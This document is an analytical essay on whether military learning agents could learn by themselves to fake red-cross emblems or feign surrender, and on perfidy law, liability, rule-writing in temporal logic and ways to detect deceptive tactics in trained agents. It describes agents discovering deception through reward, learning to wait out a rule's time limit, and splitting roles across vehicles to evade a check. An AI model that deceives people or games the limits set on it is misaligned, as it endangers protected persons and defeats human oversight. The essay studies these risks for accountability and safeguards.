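A learning agent can misuse a red cross without anyone knowing, whereas in the past someone almost always knew, because a person had to paint the sign or raise the flag. Lawyers disagree about whether misuse that no person knew about can be perfidy, whether tricking a machine counts as deceiving an enemy, and who is responsible.

### How an agent could come to imitate the Red Cross

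In Articles of War's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), the legal researcher Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, who runs a defence technology company, consider a cyber defence agent. This is software that detects attacks on a military network and chooses its own responses. They argue that it could learn to pose as the ICRC in four steps:

1. The developers set a goal, such as minimising successful attacks, and let the agent find the means.
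2. The agent learns from past data that attackers hit ICRC systems less often, or reads online that the organisation enjoys legal protection.
3. It already has tools for deception, because such agents commonly deploy decoys, including fake systems that resemble someone else's.
4. It makes its own network look like the ICRC's, and a law-abiding attacker leaves the network alone.

Kwik and Wiese consider this feasible, but they support the claim with reasoning rather than an experiment. An agent in a simulated network can imitate the ICRC only if the developers have given it a suitable decoy or a tool for making one. It must also learn that attackers spare the ICRC, either by facing one that does or from some other source. An agent built on a language model could already know this and be able to write a fake web page. The Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?*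 (2025) adds that such agents work at machine speed, so the false site could be online before an operator notices.

### Breaking the rules without intent

Kwik and Wiese argue that misusing the red cross emblem breaches the law even if the operators didn't know about it, because the ban is absolute. They quote a legal commentary that finds a breach "whether or not deception was consummated". This means only that the deception need not succeed, and doesn't settle whether somebody must know about it. But the general law on state responsibility supports their conclusion. A state can breach an obligation whatever it intended, unless the particular rule requires intent, and the rule on the red cross doesn't. The same article of the Protocol forbids misusing a flag of truce only if the misuse is deliberate, so a state would have a better defence if its agent had learned by itself to misuse the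 white flag.

Kwik and Wiese think that posing as a civilian network is generally lawful, much like camouflage, as long as the agent only defends. Posing as an enemy network is lawful if the rule about enemy signs is read narrowly, but not if it is read broadly.

A perfidious attack requires intent to betray the enemy's confidence. *Warfare* (2026) sets out the argument that a machine has no *mens rea* (the criminal law term for a guilty mind). Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, notes that lawyers generally take perfidy to require a mind capable of consciousness and intentionality. Velenczei mainly asks whether a machine can be the victim of perfidy, but the same requirement would prevent a machine from committing it. On this view, a deadly attack using a vehicle disguised as an ambulance is not perfidy if no person meant to exploit the enemy's restraint.

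In their Lieber Institute article, White, Kwik and Velenczei also look for intent in people, asking whether those who designed, deployed or directed a system did so in order to exploit legal protection. Their definition of "AI-to-AI perfidy" deliberately excludes tactics that a learning system discovered and no one foresaw. They consider such tactics important but leave open how the law should treat them and what standard of recklessness or foreseeability should apply.

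The best argument for dropping the intent requirement is that the ban is meant to protect trust, and soldiers who survive an attack by a false ambulance will trust the next ambulance less whether or not a person planned the attack. But the treaty explicitly requires intent, and without that requirement an accident could count as perfidy, such as when a faulty transponder sends a medical code shortly before an attack. The emblem ban already covers such accidents.

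The ban on misusing emblems doesn't cover every deception. Suppose an armed robot learns to stop and lower its gun as if surrendering, then shoots the soldiers who approach. It has shown no emblem, so that ban doesn't clearly apply, and if nobody intended the trick, neither does the ban on perfidy. The gap is widest the first time the robot does this. If the people in charge learn what it does and keep using it unchanged, they will find it much harder to deny intent.

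### Whether deceiving a machine counts

Price makes the most detailed case that perfidy requires a deceived human. In his main example, an enemy kills defence officials by sending their pacemakers malware disguised as updates from the manufacturer. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts considered this perfidy, but Price agrees with the minority, who held that "confidence presupposes human involvement". He argues that an "adversary" can be one soldier or a whole army but not a computer, and that computers don't have beliefs. The International Criminal Court's definition of the crime and the American rule for military commissions both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons".

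Price also has practical reasons. Cyberspace is almost entirely civilian, so militaries have to hide their code among civilian code, and he expects states to ignore a rule that forbids this. He also thinks armies should guard their computer systems themselves, as they already have to guard their passwords.

Price acknowledges that his view has an awkward result. If the pacemaker installs updates automatically, the killing isn't perfidy, but if the owner has to accept the update on a phone, it is, even though the malware and the death are the same. He replies that the law often draws arbitrary lines, and that this ban is about betrayed trust between people, since combatants are lawful targets anyway.

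Velenczei and Kwik, who wrote the Lieber Institute article with White, used to hold similar views. In 2025 Velenczei called an autonomous system's capacity to be deceived in the legal sense "highly limited, if not impossible". In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), Kwik preferred the reading that only a human can be fooled, because machines are "just executing their programming". With White, they now argue for a functional test, under which the enemy's system is deceived if a false signal induces it to act as the law requires towards protected people. Under this test, software that labels a convoy as medical and therefore withholds a lawful strike has relied on the signal. They base the test on the purpose of the ban, which is to keep signals of protection reliable.

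Their main practical argument, which the convoy example illustrated, is what they call the compliance paradox. The more faithfully a military builds its automated defences to respect protected signs, the easier those defences are to exploit. If deceiving an automatic gun were legal, an army whose gun spared marked vehicles would lose more soldiers than one whose gun ignored markers, and it could protect its soldiers by making the gun worse at obeying the law.

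Some scholars think machines may be harder to deceive because they feel neither fear nor pity. White, Kwik and Velenczei answer that machines are vulnerable because they follow rules predictably, and an enemy can map and probe those rules. Reinforcement learning is well suited to this probing, since an agent can test a simulated copy of the enemy's system millions of times.

Price foresaw part of this problem. He mentions stickers that a weapon would classify as a red cross but people wouldn't notice, and warns that forces might respond by lowering their systems' standards. He would extend the emblem rule to images that a machine would classify as an emblem. This is a good solution for emblems because breaking the emblem rule doesn't require deceiving anyone. But it wouldn't help with feigned surrender or wounds, which need no emblem.

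Other signals are even harder to classify. White, Kwik and Velenczei describe a transmission that sounds like random noise to people but that enemy software identifies as a medical convoy. Kwik had earlier argued that making a system output a protected label, such as "civilian", is better evidence of an intent to abuse the law than merely making it miss a target. A reviewer with access to the simulated enemy's classifier can check which happened. If the gun held fire because the classifier output "ambulance", the agent used a protected cue, but if the classifier detected nothing, the agent had only hidden itself.

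The functional test fits the purpose of the ban better, though a criminal court bound by the words "one or more persons" would struggle to apply it. The two views often lead to the same result, because a person who cancels a strike on a machine's advice has also been deceived. They lead to different results when a weapon holds fire automatically, because no person is deceived. Developers would be wise to assume that the functional test applies, since their agent loses little by not posing as an ambulance to machines.

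### Who is responsible

Responsibility depends partly on what people knew. Someone who acts with intent, in the ordinary sense, wants the result. Kwik describes knowledge as being virtually certain that the result will happen, and recklessness as suspecting that it is highly probable and going ahead anyway. Foreseeability depends instead on what a reasonable person would have expected, so it can count against someone who never thought about the danger.

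Deploying an agent can meet the standard for recklessness even if the agent rarely uses a deceptive tactic. Suppose a vehicle shows a false medical marker in 2 of 1,000 simulated crossings and the army plans 500 real ones. If the real rate is the same, the chance of at least one false marker is about 63%. A developer who has seen these figures can't claim that the first case was unforeseeable.

Developers could face criminal charges or civil claims. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and treats people as intending a result if they know it will follow in the ordinary course of events. That might include a developer who knew the agent would almost always use the false marker, but recklessness would probably not be enough. How this applies to learning systems is unsettled. The ICCBA, the association of lawyers who practise at the court, complained that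 a draft of the prosecutor's policy on cyber-enabled crimes did not sufficiently address opaque or semi-autonomous AI. According to ASIL, the American Society of International Law, the policy issued in December 2025 affirms that the court's statute applies fully in cyberspace. That does not settle whose knowledge counts when an agent finds the tactic itself.

Civil law can be less demanding. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects developers to argue that nobody could have predicted the exact chain of events that led an agent to injure someone. Abungu responds that the test in American negligence law should be whether the general category of harm was foreseeable, and that developers often make their systems unpredictable by choosing performance over interpretability. In the checkpoint case, the category would be "the agent misuses a protective sign", and the developers would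 not need to have predicted which sign or which road. The proposal covers personal injury cases in the United States and would still exclude outlandish harms. It does little to settle whether an enemy soldier's family could sue a weapons maker.

Commanders seem obvious candidates for blame, since they decide to use the agent. *Warfare* suggests that whoever made this decision may be a better candidate than the machine. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons have affirmed human responsibility and a responsible chain of command. It also notes that an autonomous system may act faster than a commander can intervene, or while out of contact.

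Command responsibility, the doctrine that holds commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, doesn't fit well when no person ordered the deception. According to a comment on the ICC Forum, the doctrine presupposes crimes by subordinates, and the ICC tries only natural persons. If the agent isn't a person and no human committed the crime, the commander had no subordinate's crime to prevent or punish. Showing that the deception was foreseeable may not solve this problem, because the Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* treats foreseeability as a side issue at most for command responsibility.

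The commander's own decision is a more promising basis for applying the law. A commander who sends out the vehicle after reading a report about the false marker makes a choice that a court can judge. A commander who relied on the developer's assurances has a fairly good defence, because nobody can expect an officer to find a hidden tactic by inspecting a neural network.

States can escape responsibility less easily than individuals. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* argues that military AI complicates individual responsibility but raises no unique problems for state responsibility. A state that violates a rule must usually make reparation, and this doesn't require finding a guilty individual first unless the rule requires intent. A state can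 therefore be responsible for its AI agent's misuse of the red cross even if no person is guilty.

A state might still plead *force majeure*, a defence for events outside its control. Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, explains that an irresistible force or unforeseen event must have made it materially impossible for the state to obey the law, and the state must not have caused the situation or assumed the risk. Albader argues that the plea always fails for autonomous weapons, because a state that deploys one accepts the risk that it will malfunction. Past accidents have also put states on notice, including one in 2007 in which a semi-autonomous South African weapon killed several of the country's own soldiers.

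Using a weapon doesn't always mean accepting every risk, though. Albader also mentions that the UN's International Law Commission accepted that the defence might cover bombs that fall from a military aircraft in distress. The case is much weaker for an agent that learned to show a false marker. The agent did what its reward encouraged, without interference from a storm or engine failure, and the state could have removed the marker.

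### What published warnings change

White, Kwik and Velenczei expect that a state might call a deceptive tactic an "unforeseen byproduct" of learning. Testing this claim would probably require forensic access to the system, technical knowledge of what it can do, and insight into earlier design choices. The injured side will seldom have any of these in wartime, so it may have to argue from what everyone in the field should have known.

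Kwik and Wiese's step-by-step account of how an agent could learn to imitate the Red Cross has been public since December 2025. A developer could object that it concerns computer networks, reports no experiment, and shows only that the tactic is possible. This objection has some force, because no published military simulation has shown an agent abusing a protected cue. But in games with hidden information, agents had already learned to mislead without being asked, and misusing a sign that makes opponents hold fire is a small extension of that behavior.

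These warnings therefore weaken a claim that the tactic was unforeseeable. They help prove recklessness only against people who knew about them, and they don't prove that anyone intended the deception. If the law considered only actual knowledge, a team that tested its agent and found the false marker would be in more legal trouble than a team that never looked, so developers would have a reason not to investigate. Foreseeability reduces that incentive because it also counts against a team that should have looked.

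### The checkpoint vehicle under two histories

Suppose the vehicle shows its false medical marker, human guards let it pass, and it then opens fire and kills one of them. The developers never told it to use the marker.

In one scenario, the developers had seen the agent choose the marker in 96% of simulated crossings. They mentioned this in a report but delivered the agent unchanged because it crossed successfully so often.

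In the other case, the simulated guards treated marked and unmarked vehicles alike, so the marker gave no advantage and the developers never saw the agent come to prefer it. After delivery, the vehicle kept learning from real guards, who spared ambulances, and it came to prefer the marker.

| | Developers had seen the tactic | Developers had not seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on misusing the emblem | Breached | Breached |
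| Perfidy | Arguable, if knowing what the agent would do counts as intent | Probably not, the first time |
| Developers | Possible criminal liability for those who knew; strong evidence for a negligence claim | Crime unlikely; negligence arguable, because the agent kept learning with the marker available |
| Commander | Depends on whether the report reached them | Probably not guilty of a crime, unless someone had warned them |
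| State's plea of *force majeure* | Fails | Very weak, because the state let the vehicle keep learning and could have removed the marker |

If an automatic gun, rather than the guards, had held fire and no person had been deceived, Price would find no perfidy in either history. Under the functional test, the answers in the table would stay the same, and the emblem ban applies in every version.

In the second history, once the developers and the commander learn how the vehicle got through, they are in much the same position as people who had seen the tactic in simulation. If they send the vehicle out again with the marker still available, they can no longer say they didn't know.

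## Writing the limits so that a machine can be held to them

Developers who know that their vehicle might fake a medical marker need to write rules about events that a computer can record, because they can't program the vehicle to obey the law of war directly. Software can check whether the vehicle displayed a red cross at 10:04 and fired at 10:09, but not whether anyone intended to betray a guard's confidence. Any rule based on recorded events will forbid some conduct that the law permits and miss some that the law forbids.

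### Two rules in words and in logic

The easier one is an emblem rule: an agent that is not entitled to a listed protected cue never emits it. "Entitled" here means that the force's own register lists the vehicle as, for example, an ambulance. The agent must have no way to edit that register. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds over time, the rule is

G (emit(c) → entitled(c)), for every cue c on the list

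G means "at every step", and the arrow means "if … then". emit(c) is true when the agent displays or transmits the cue c, and entitled(c) is true when the register gives the vehicle the right to do so. A program can check the formula against a log of the agent's actions, one step at a time. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, calls a requirement of this kind an invariant goal. The agent has to respect an invariant goal throughout, unlike a goal it can complete, such as driving to the far side of the checkpoint.

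The emblem rule loses little in translation, because the law also forbids the false display whatever its purpose or result. Perfidy depends on intent, so it needs a more cautious substitute: after any false protected cue, neither the agent nor its team attacks within a set time. In symbols,

G (false → G≤T ¬attack)

Here ¬ means "not", T is a number of steps, and G≤T means "at this step and at each of the next T steps". The statement "false" holds whenever the agent emits a protected cue that it has no right to. The statement "attack" holds whenever the agent or a member of its team fires a weapon or captures someone. It includes capture because the stricter reading of the ban on perfidy is safer.

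This attack rule requires no finding about belief, intent or injury, so it is stricter than the ban on perfidy and forbids even attacks that hurt nobody. It is useful even when an agent obeys the emblem rule and never shows a false emblem, because it should have a longer list of cues. Soldiers may lawfully play dead to avoid capture, so "appears wounded" belongs on the attack rule's list but not the emblem rule's. The attack rule also covers accidental signals, such as a medical code sent by a faulty transponder.

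### Running the rules at the checkpoint

Suppose one step lasts a minute and T is 30. The clock restarts at every step when the false cue is visible, so a vehicle that shows the marker until minute 4 may not attack until minute 35.

| What happens | Emblem rule | Attack rule | The law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle shows the marker until minute 4 and shoots a guard at minute 5 | Broken | Broken | Emblem misuse, and perfidy if someone intended the betrayal |
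| The vehicle does the same but shoots at minute 35 | Broken | Kept | Emblem misuse; perfidy less certain under the American handbook because of the delay |
| One vehicle shows the marker, and another, which the developers did not count as part of the team, shoots at minute 5 | Broken | Kept | As in the first row |
| The vehicle sends a medical transponder code that is on neither list and shoots at minute 5 | Kept | Kept | As in the first row |
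| A genuine ambulance that is missing from the register shows its red cross until minute 4 | Reported as broken | Stops the team attacking until minute 35 | Lawful |

An agent can easily learn to wait out the time limit. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 for an attack after getting through, and each minute of delay multiplies the reward by 0.99. Waiting from minute 5 to minute 35 reduces the reward to 0.74. The vehicle gets through 95% of the time with the marker, so the expected reward is still 0.70, compared with 0.30 for approaching unmarked and attacking at once. T would have to be about 115 minutes before the agent did equally well without the marker. That figure depends on the discount used in training, not on how long a guard's trust lasts. The emblem rule would still catch the false marker, but if the agent had pretended to be wounded instead, neither rule would catch the delayed attack.

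Replacing the clock with an event closes this gap:

G (false → (¬attack W clear))

W means that the statement before it holds until the statement after it becomes true, or forever if that never happens. A commander would set "clear" once the encounter was over and the enemy no longer relied on the cue. The agent can't escape the restriction by waiting, but it may lose the use of its weapons for much longer than necessary.

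Agents could also learn to split the work between vehicles, because a shared reward is the same whichever of them fires. The team should therefore include at least every agent that shares a reward or a mission plan. Including the whole army would be excessive, because guns 50 kilometres away would then have to hold fire over one faulty transponder. The second vehicle must also know what the first one displayed, which it may not if the radio link fails.

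The most serious of these errors is when the software stops a genuine ambulance from showing its red cross, because the guards then see an unmarked vehicle, and in this example only 30% of those get through. A medical officer should be able to correct the register on the spot, even though the agent can't.

### Conduct and data that work like signs

Developers can give displaying a red cross its own entry on the action list, but feigned surrender has no such entry because it consists of ordinary actions. A robot that stops, lowers its gun and waits could be feigning surrender or saving fuel. Developers could define a surrender cue as "stationary, gun lowered and within 200 metres of the enemy for 20 seconds", but this definition would sometimes include parked vehicles, and an agent could learn to evade it by waiting only 19 seconds.

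Feigned damage is harder still, because the agent's log is the same whether the enemy leaves a smoking vehicle alone because it looks useless or because its crew seems wounded. If the enemy knows that nobody is aboard, only the first reason is possible.

A cue that deceives automated defences may not look like anything in particular. White, Kwik and Velenczei describe a noise-like transmission that enemy software mistakes for a medical convoy, and no list of signs would include it.

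Lists are quick to check and easy for a lawyer to read, but even a longer list can leave gaps. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey of attempts to build ethical rules into machines, points out that designers have to decide in advance which rules to include, so the machine copes badly with situations they did not foresee. The problem is worse with a learning agent, because if nine false cues are blocked and a tenth works, training will lead the agent to the tenth.

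Another approach is to test whether the enemy's restraint depended on the cue. Reviewers can run the same encounter twice in a simulator with the same random numbers, changing only one thing in the second run: they switch off the simulated enemy's rule against firing on protected people. At the checkpoint, a marked vehicle would then get through about 30% of the time instead of 95%, which would show that the restraint came from the law. After a feigned retreat, switching off the rule changes nothing. With the smoking vehicle, reviewers can tell from the result which reason the enemy had for holding fire. The test also catches the noise-like transmission, which nobody had listed.

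Genuine and false ambulances produce the same test result, so reviewers still have to check the register. They also need a simulated enemy whose legal restraint can be turned off without changing anything else. That is easy with a scripted opponent but not with a neural network, because a second network trained without the restraint might differ in other ways. The vehicle can't run the test in the field because it doesn't have the enemy's software. The test is most useful before deployment, for finding cues that belong on the list.

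### Definitions of intention

The third approach is to define intention precisely enough to look for it in the agent. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) starts from a legal scholar's definition, under which a person acts intending to cause X if they want X, believe the action might cause it, and act because of that belief. The paper argues that a reward can stand in for wanting, and that training stands in for belief by making successful actions more likely. It concedes that this may stretch "belief" too far for an agent that has no model of the world.

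*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention without looking inside the agent. In its basic definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good with the same outcome guaranteed. Someone who burns down a garage for the insurance intends to get the money, because they would not set the fire if the money were coming anyway. They do not intend to destroy a neighbour's car inside, because they would still set the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

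In the checkpoint example, the outcome to test is that the guards mistake the vehicle for an ambulance. If they were certain to make this mistake even without the marker, the unmarked vehicle would also get through 95% of the time, so the agent intends the mistake as a means of getting through. The marker might also make the vehicle easier to see from the air. Ensuring that the unmarked vehicle was just as visible would not improve its chances with the guards, so the added visibility is a side effect.

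Ward and colleagues applied the idea to trained agents, using earlier experiments with the video game CoinRun. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it kept moving right, so it did not intend to get the coin. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, changed course to collect them, so getting the coin was part of what it intended.

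These agents could see where the coin was, but the checkpoint agent can't see that the guards have already decided to let it pass. It would keep showing the marker, and the test would wrongly clear it. Researchers would have to retrain it against the changed guards. The marker would then give it no advantage, and under the earlier update rule the agent would stay at 50% instead of reaching 96%.

Changing one fact in a test can also change more than researchers want. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. The added sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to what it was translating. That explanation is at least as likely as the literal reading of the test, which is that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

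Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, produce a score instead. They calculate the probability that an event happens under the agent's policy (P), under the policy that makes it most likely (Pmax) and under the one that makes it least likely (Pmin). The intention quotient is

(P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

The scope of agency, Pmax − Pmin, measures how much the agent could affect the event. When the scope is at least 0.5, the suggested thresholds are a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and a quotient of at most 0.25 as evidence against it.

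Their example is a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18, because by then the car could do little to avoid the collision. They therefore varied the ice, the pedestrian's caution and a parked truck that blocked the view. Over 21 such scenarios the average quotient was 0.84 and the scope 0.50, enough to count as evidence that the car had aimed for the pedestrian. Results for a second car were still inconclusive after 100 scenarios, and a third car scored 0.14.

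The checkpoint agent, which shows the marker 96% of the time, gets a quotient of 0.96 for "gets through", with a scope of 0.65. Getting through is harmless in itself, and an agent that had learned to take a better road could score the same, so the event has to describe the betrayal. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) writes the intended outcome as a logical formula, which here could be "false marker, and guards hold fire, and agent shoots a guard". Suppose the agent shoots, at random, in a tenth of the crossings where the guards have let it through with the marker. The most treacherous policy would achieve the event 95% of the time and this agent achieves it about 9% of the time, so its quotient is about 0.10. The suggested thresholds would treat that as evidence *against* intention, although no court would acquit a soldier because they shot only one in ten of the people who trusted them.

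The score also requires an accurate model of the environment and can't show what the agent believes. Cano Córdoba and colleagues note that a neural network would first have to be translated into a form their method can handle. Sifakis objects more generally that behaviour alone can't establish trustworthiness, which also requires intentional action and an understanding of norms. That standard is reasonable for a colleague, but designers can prevent a weapon from displaying a red cross even if it doesn't understand why the display is prohibited. For now, definitions of intention seem more useful for investigating an agent than for limiting what it does.

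### Rules of engagement and a published checkpoint rule set

A force can also forbid deception that the law permits. An unmarked approach is lawful, for instance, but a commander could require national markings near any checkpoint:

G (near_checkpoint → own_markings)

Rules of engagement can narrow what the law allows but never widen it. For example, they could ban enemy uniforms even for scouting, or require an officer's approval before a vehicle fakes damage.

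Published examples of machine-readable limits are rare. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) provides one for a simulated checkpoint that a language model guards with drones, ground vehicles and robots. Its 30 rules cover engagement, workflow and what each machine can do, and each has a priority of critical, high or medium. The critical rules include identifying unknown vehicles before escalating, trying to calm a situation before using force, and defaulting to defensive monitoring when intent is unclear. An operator's instructions cannot override the rules of engagement.

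The rules cover the defender's side of the checkpoint example and would make the defender fairly law-abiding. If the system suspects that noncombatants are present, it may only observe and report. An attacker could exploit that restraint with a false ambulance, though the requirement to identify vehicles gives the defender some protection. None of the 30 rules limits what the system's own machines may display, transmit or pretend. For example, only ground robots may issue spoken warnings, but no rule stops them from announcing a false truce.

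Adding an emblem rule to the list would not be enough. For each command, the software gives the planning model only the three rules whose wording is most similar to the command. "Get a vehicle past the west gate" resembles the rules about gates, so the model might never be given a ban on false red crosses. The same model, with a different prompt, then judges the plan. Solanki and colleagues tested four models on ten commands, and one succeeded on all ten. When told to send everything to the east gate, some models broke a rule by leaving other gates uncovered, but the judging model could still count this as a success if the plan met the overall aim. A plan that uses a false emblem must be judged a failure even if it meets the aim.

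Two of the rules also conflict. One requires at least one machine at each gate "at all times". The other forbids moving all of them "unless a confirmed threat requires it", which implies that a confirmed threat would justify leaving a gate empty. Both have high priority, so the ranking doesn't settle which one applies.

*Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) requires that no two rules in a set conflict and that no rule override another. Two rules conflict if every change of state that activates both satisfies one and breaks the other. This check catches outright contradictions but misses rules that clash only in some situations. For example, a rule to keep every gate covered and a rule to send home machines with low batteries clash only when a machine covering a gate runs low and no spare can replace it.

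The rules need an order for those cases, and how developers implement it matters. Nallur describes a robot whose makers encoded three ranked laws as penalties of different sizes, and warns that a small coding error could reverse its priorities. Even correct penalties can fail. Suppose a false marker incurs a penalty of 10, each crossing earns 1, and one marker is enough to cover a convoy of 20 vehicles. If the marker raises the expected number of crossings from 6 to 19, the agent gains by breaking the rule. Another method in the survey picks the plan that violates the fewest ethical concerns, but it would choose a plan with one false red cross over a plan with two late reports. A strict order avoids both problems. The software compares plans first on the law, then on rules of engagement if they tie, and on the mission last.

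### Orders as executable clauses

*Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, proposes a much more elaborate scheme. A defence force would register each autonomous system, and its officers would turn rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan into "smart legal instruments". Each programmable clause pairs a paragraph of an ordinary military order with a rule that states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice required. Before the system acts, a separate component checks these clauses and can allow the act, deny it or refer it to a named commander. For some kinds of attack, several officers' systems would all have to approve.

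In the paper's fictional example, a search-and-rescue drone flies through mountains where it is likely to lose contact. Four clauses run on a chip inside the drone, and two run at headquarters, which checks the drone's records when the link returns. The plan also sets the limits at which the drone loses its authority if it stays out of contact.

Much of the proposal would suit the two deception rules. The register could be used to decide whether "entitled" applies, and the records of each decision would show which vehicle emitted a false cue and when its team attacked. For allied forces, the proposal includes contracts that record each state's restrictions, which could accommodate the disagreement over whether perfidy covers capture.

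The proposal's section on defence covers only spoofing by an enemy, who might pose as a friendly system or turn a captured device against its owner. Its remedy, verifying the other system's credentials, helps a force avoid being deceived but doesn't stop its own agent from deceiving others, so someone would have to write the emblem and attack clauses. Those clauses would have the weaknesses of any list, since checking an act against an order doesn't show how the enemy's classifier will label it. The paper leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later work and lists empirical validation among its open questions.

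### Research on measuring compliance

DARPA's *ASIMOV* programme is working on part of this problem. It aims to measure how ethically difficult a scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it, but does not build such systems. DARPA (2024) awarded seven contracts for different approaches, but its programme description gives no benchmark results. A scale of difficulty could be useful here, because an agent can avoid using a red cross marker much more easily when an open road is available than when the marker is its only way through.

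*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The best model averaged 95.4% and the worst 81.1%, though newer models have since replaced many of those tested. The test measures whether a model can pick out the right rule, not whether it follows the rule when breaking it would win a battle. A reinforcement-learning policy that outputs only steering and fire commands can't take the test.

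CODORD is the programme closest to the task of writing the rules. DARPA's *Disruption Opportunity* describes it as a way for people to state obligations, permissions and prohibitions in English and have software turn them into logic. Applying rules of engagement is one of its intended uses, though the papers the programme lists so far include work on tax rules and regulatory text. Such a tool could save a lot of drafting, but a faithful translation of the ban on perfidy would still contain a term such as "intends_betrayal", and a person would have to decide which recorded events make it true.

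## Finding deceptive tactics in a trained agent

Written rules cover only the tactics that somebody has foreseen, so reviewers also have to search the trained agent itself. The policy is a mass of numbers with no entry for "feint", and the win rate doesn't reveal how the agent wins. A search could go in this order:

1. Record many games, against opponents of different strength.
2. Group the unusual sequences of play.
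3. Measure what an observer would infer from each group.
4. Test whether the effect on the opponent is what sustains the behaviour.
5. Have officers and lawyers label the result.

### Recording and grouping games

Each record should hold the true state of the simulation, what each side's sensors detected, every action and the random numbers, so that reviewers can rerun the game with one thing changed. Reviewers should also record earlier versions of the agent, because tactics can come and go during training. *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) describes a training run in which two agents kept switching between two ways of cooperating. It also compares two runs in which the agents learned to climb different hills but earned similar final rewards, so someone looking only at the rewards would have missed the difference.

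One method uses a neural network to compress each recorded game into a few numbers that describe what the whole group did, and a few more for each agent. A second network must then reproduce the agents' actions from those numbers. Games with similar play get similar numbers, so they form clusters. The method needs only recordings, so a defence ministry could use it on an agent even if the supplier won't reveal the agent's network.

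Omidshafiei and colleagues tested the method on OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, in which two hiders and two seekers move boxes and ramps around. They mixed 400 recordings from four stages of training, which OpenAI had labelled with names such as "fort building" and "ramp defense". The clusters matched these labels well, although the method never received them. Finding a feint is harder than recognizing the general style these labels described, because a feint may last a minute and consist of ordinary moves. The recordings also take a lot of storage. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest keeping only those that differ from known clusters, which would suit reviewers looking for new behavior.

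Some clusters are artefacts of the clustering method. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), an attempt to reproduce earlier results, found one behaviour when it grouped 60 recordings but not when it grouped 250. The number of clusters was fixed, so each had to hold more recordings, which may have made the behaviour harder to distinguish. Reviewers should therefore repeat the grouping with different settings.

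Methods that group policies also need to separate lawful deception from unlawful deception. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) judges a description of a policy mainly by how well it predicts payoffs. By that standard, a lawful feint and an attack from a vehicle disguised as an ambulance could look alike if they won equally often.

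A simple rule may be enough to find a deceptive tactic when reviewers know what they are looking for. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* applied a threshold rule and a statistical rule to logged games to identify bluffs. DQN, the reinforcement-learning program, bluffed more cautiously than CFR but more successfully. Battles have no equivalent of a weak hand that would define a bluff as clearly.

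Reviewers can learn a lot about an agent's tactics by watching where its units go, but they can miss deception. In *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, Chance, Pender and colleagues trained an agent to command the Red side in a simulated air campaign. It won 91% of campaigns, compared with 27% for a human-written plan. A heatmap showed Red fighters gathering in the southwest, where they destroyed aircraft on their way to attack Red's satellite ground station. Replays showed Red aircraft waiting just outside the range of the air defences until they could all attack together. The heatmap and replays convincingly explain how Red won, but they show only where units went, so they would not have revealed whether the waiting aircraft also made Blue expect an attack somewhere else.

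### What an observer would infer

An observer model is trained to infer an agent's intentions or hidden state from its behaviour. Reviewers give it only what the enemy's sensors would have picked up, then compare its estimate with the recorded truth. Ataraxos's belief network similarly infers the identities of hidden Stratego pieces.

Suppose an agent will attack from either the north or the south, and the observer gives each 50%. The agent sends a small force south, the observer raises the south to 90%, and the attack comes from the north. The observer's probability for the truth has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1. The loss in bits is

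log₂(probability of the truth before / probability of the truth after)

which here is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. One bit corresponds to halving the probability of the truth. The table compares this feint with other ways of approaching the same northern attack, again with invented numbers.

| What the agent does | Observer's final probability for north | Loss since the start | Loss compared with the open march |
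|---|---|---|---|
| Marches openly north | 0.95 | −0.9 bits (a gain) | 0 |
| Moves at random | 0.50 | 0 | 0.9 bits |
| Marches north unseen | 0.50 | 0 | 0.9 bits |
| Feints south | 0.10 | 2.3 bits | 3.2 bits |

Random movement doesn't change what the observer believes, which distinguishes it from misleading movement. The last column also detects concealment, because it uses the open march as its baseline. But it doesn't distinguish a hidden march from aimless wandering, so reviewers also have to check whether the agent gained anything.

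The result depends heavily on which games the observer learned from. If the agent always feints to the side opposite its real target, an observer trained on its games will learn to predict the side away from the feint, and the loss will disappear. An observer trained on open play, or on human commanders, is a better stand-in for an enemy who has never met the agent. Reviewers should use both kinds, because a tactic that fools only the observer unfamiliar with the agent will probably stop working once the enemy has seen it a few times.

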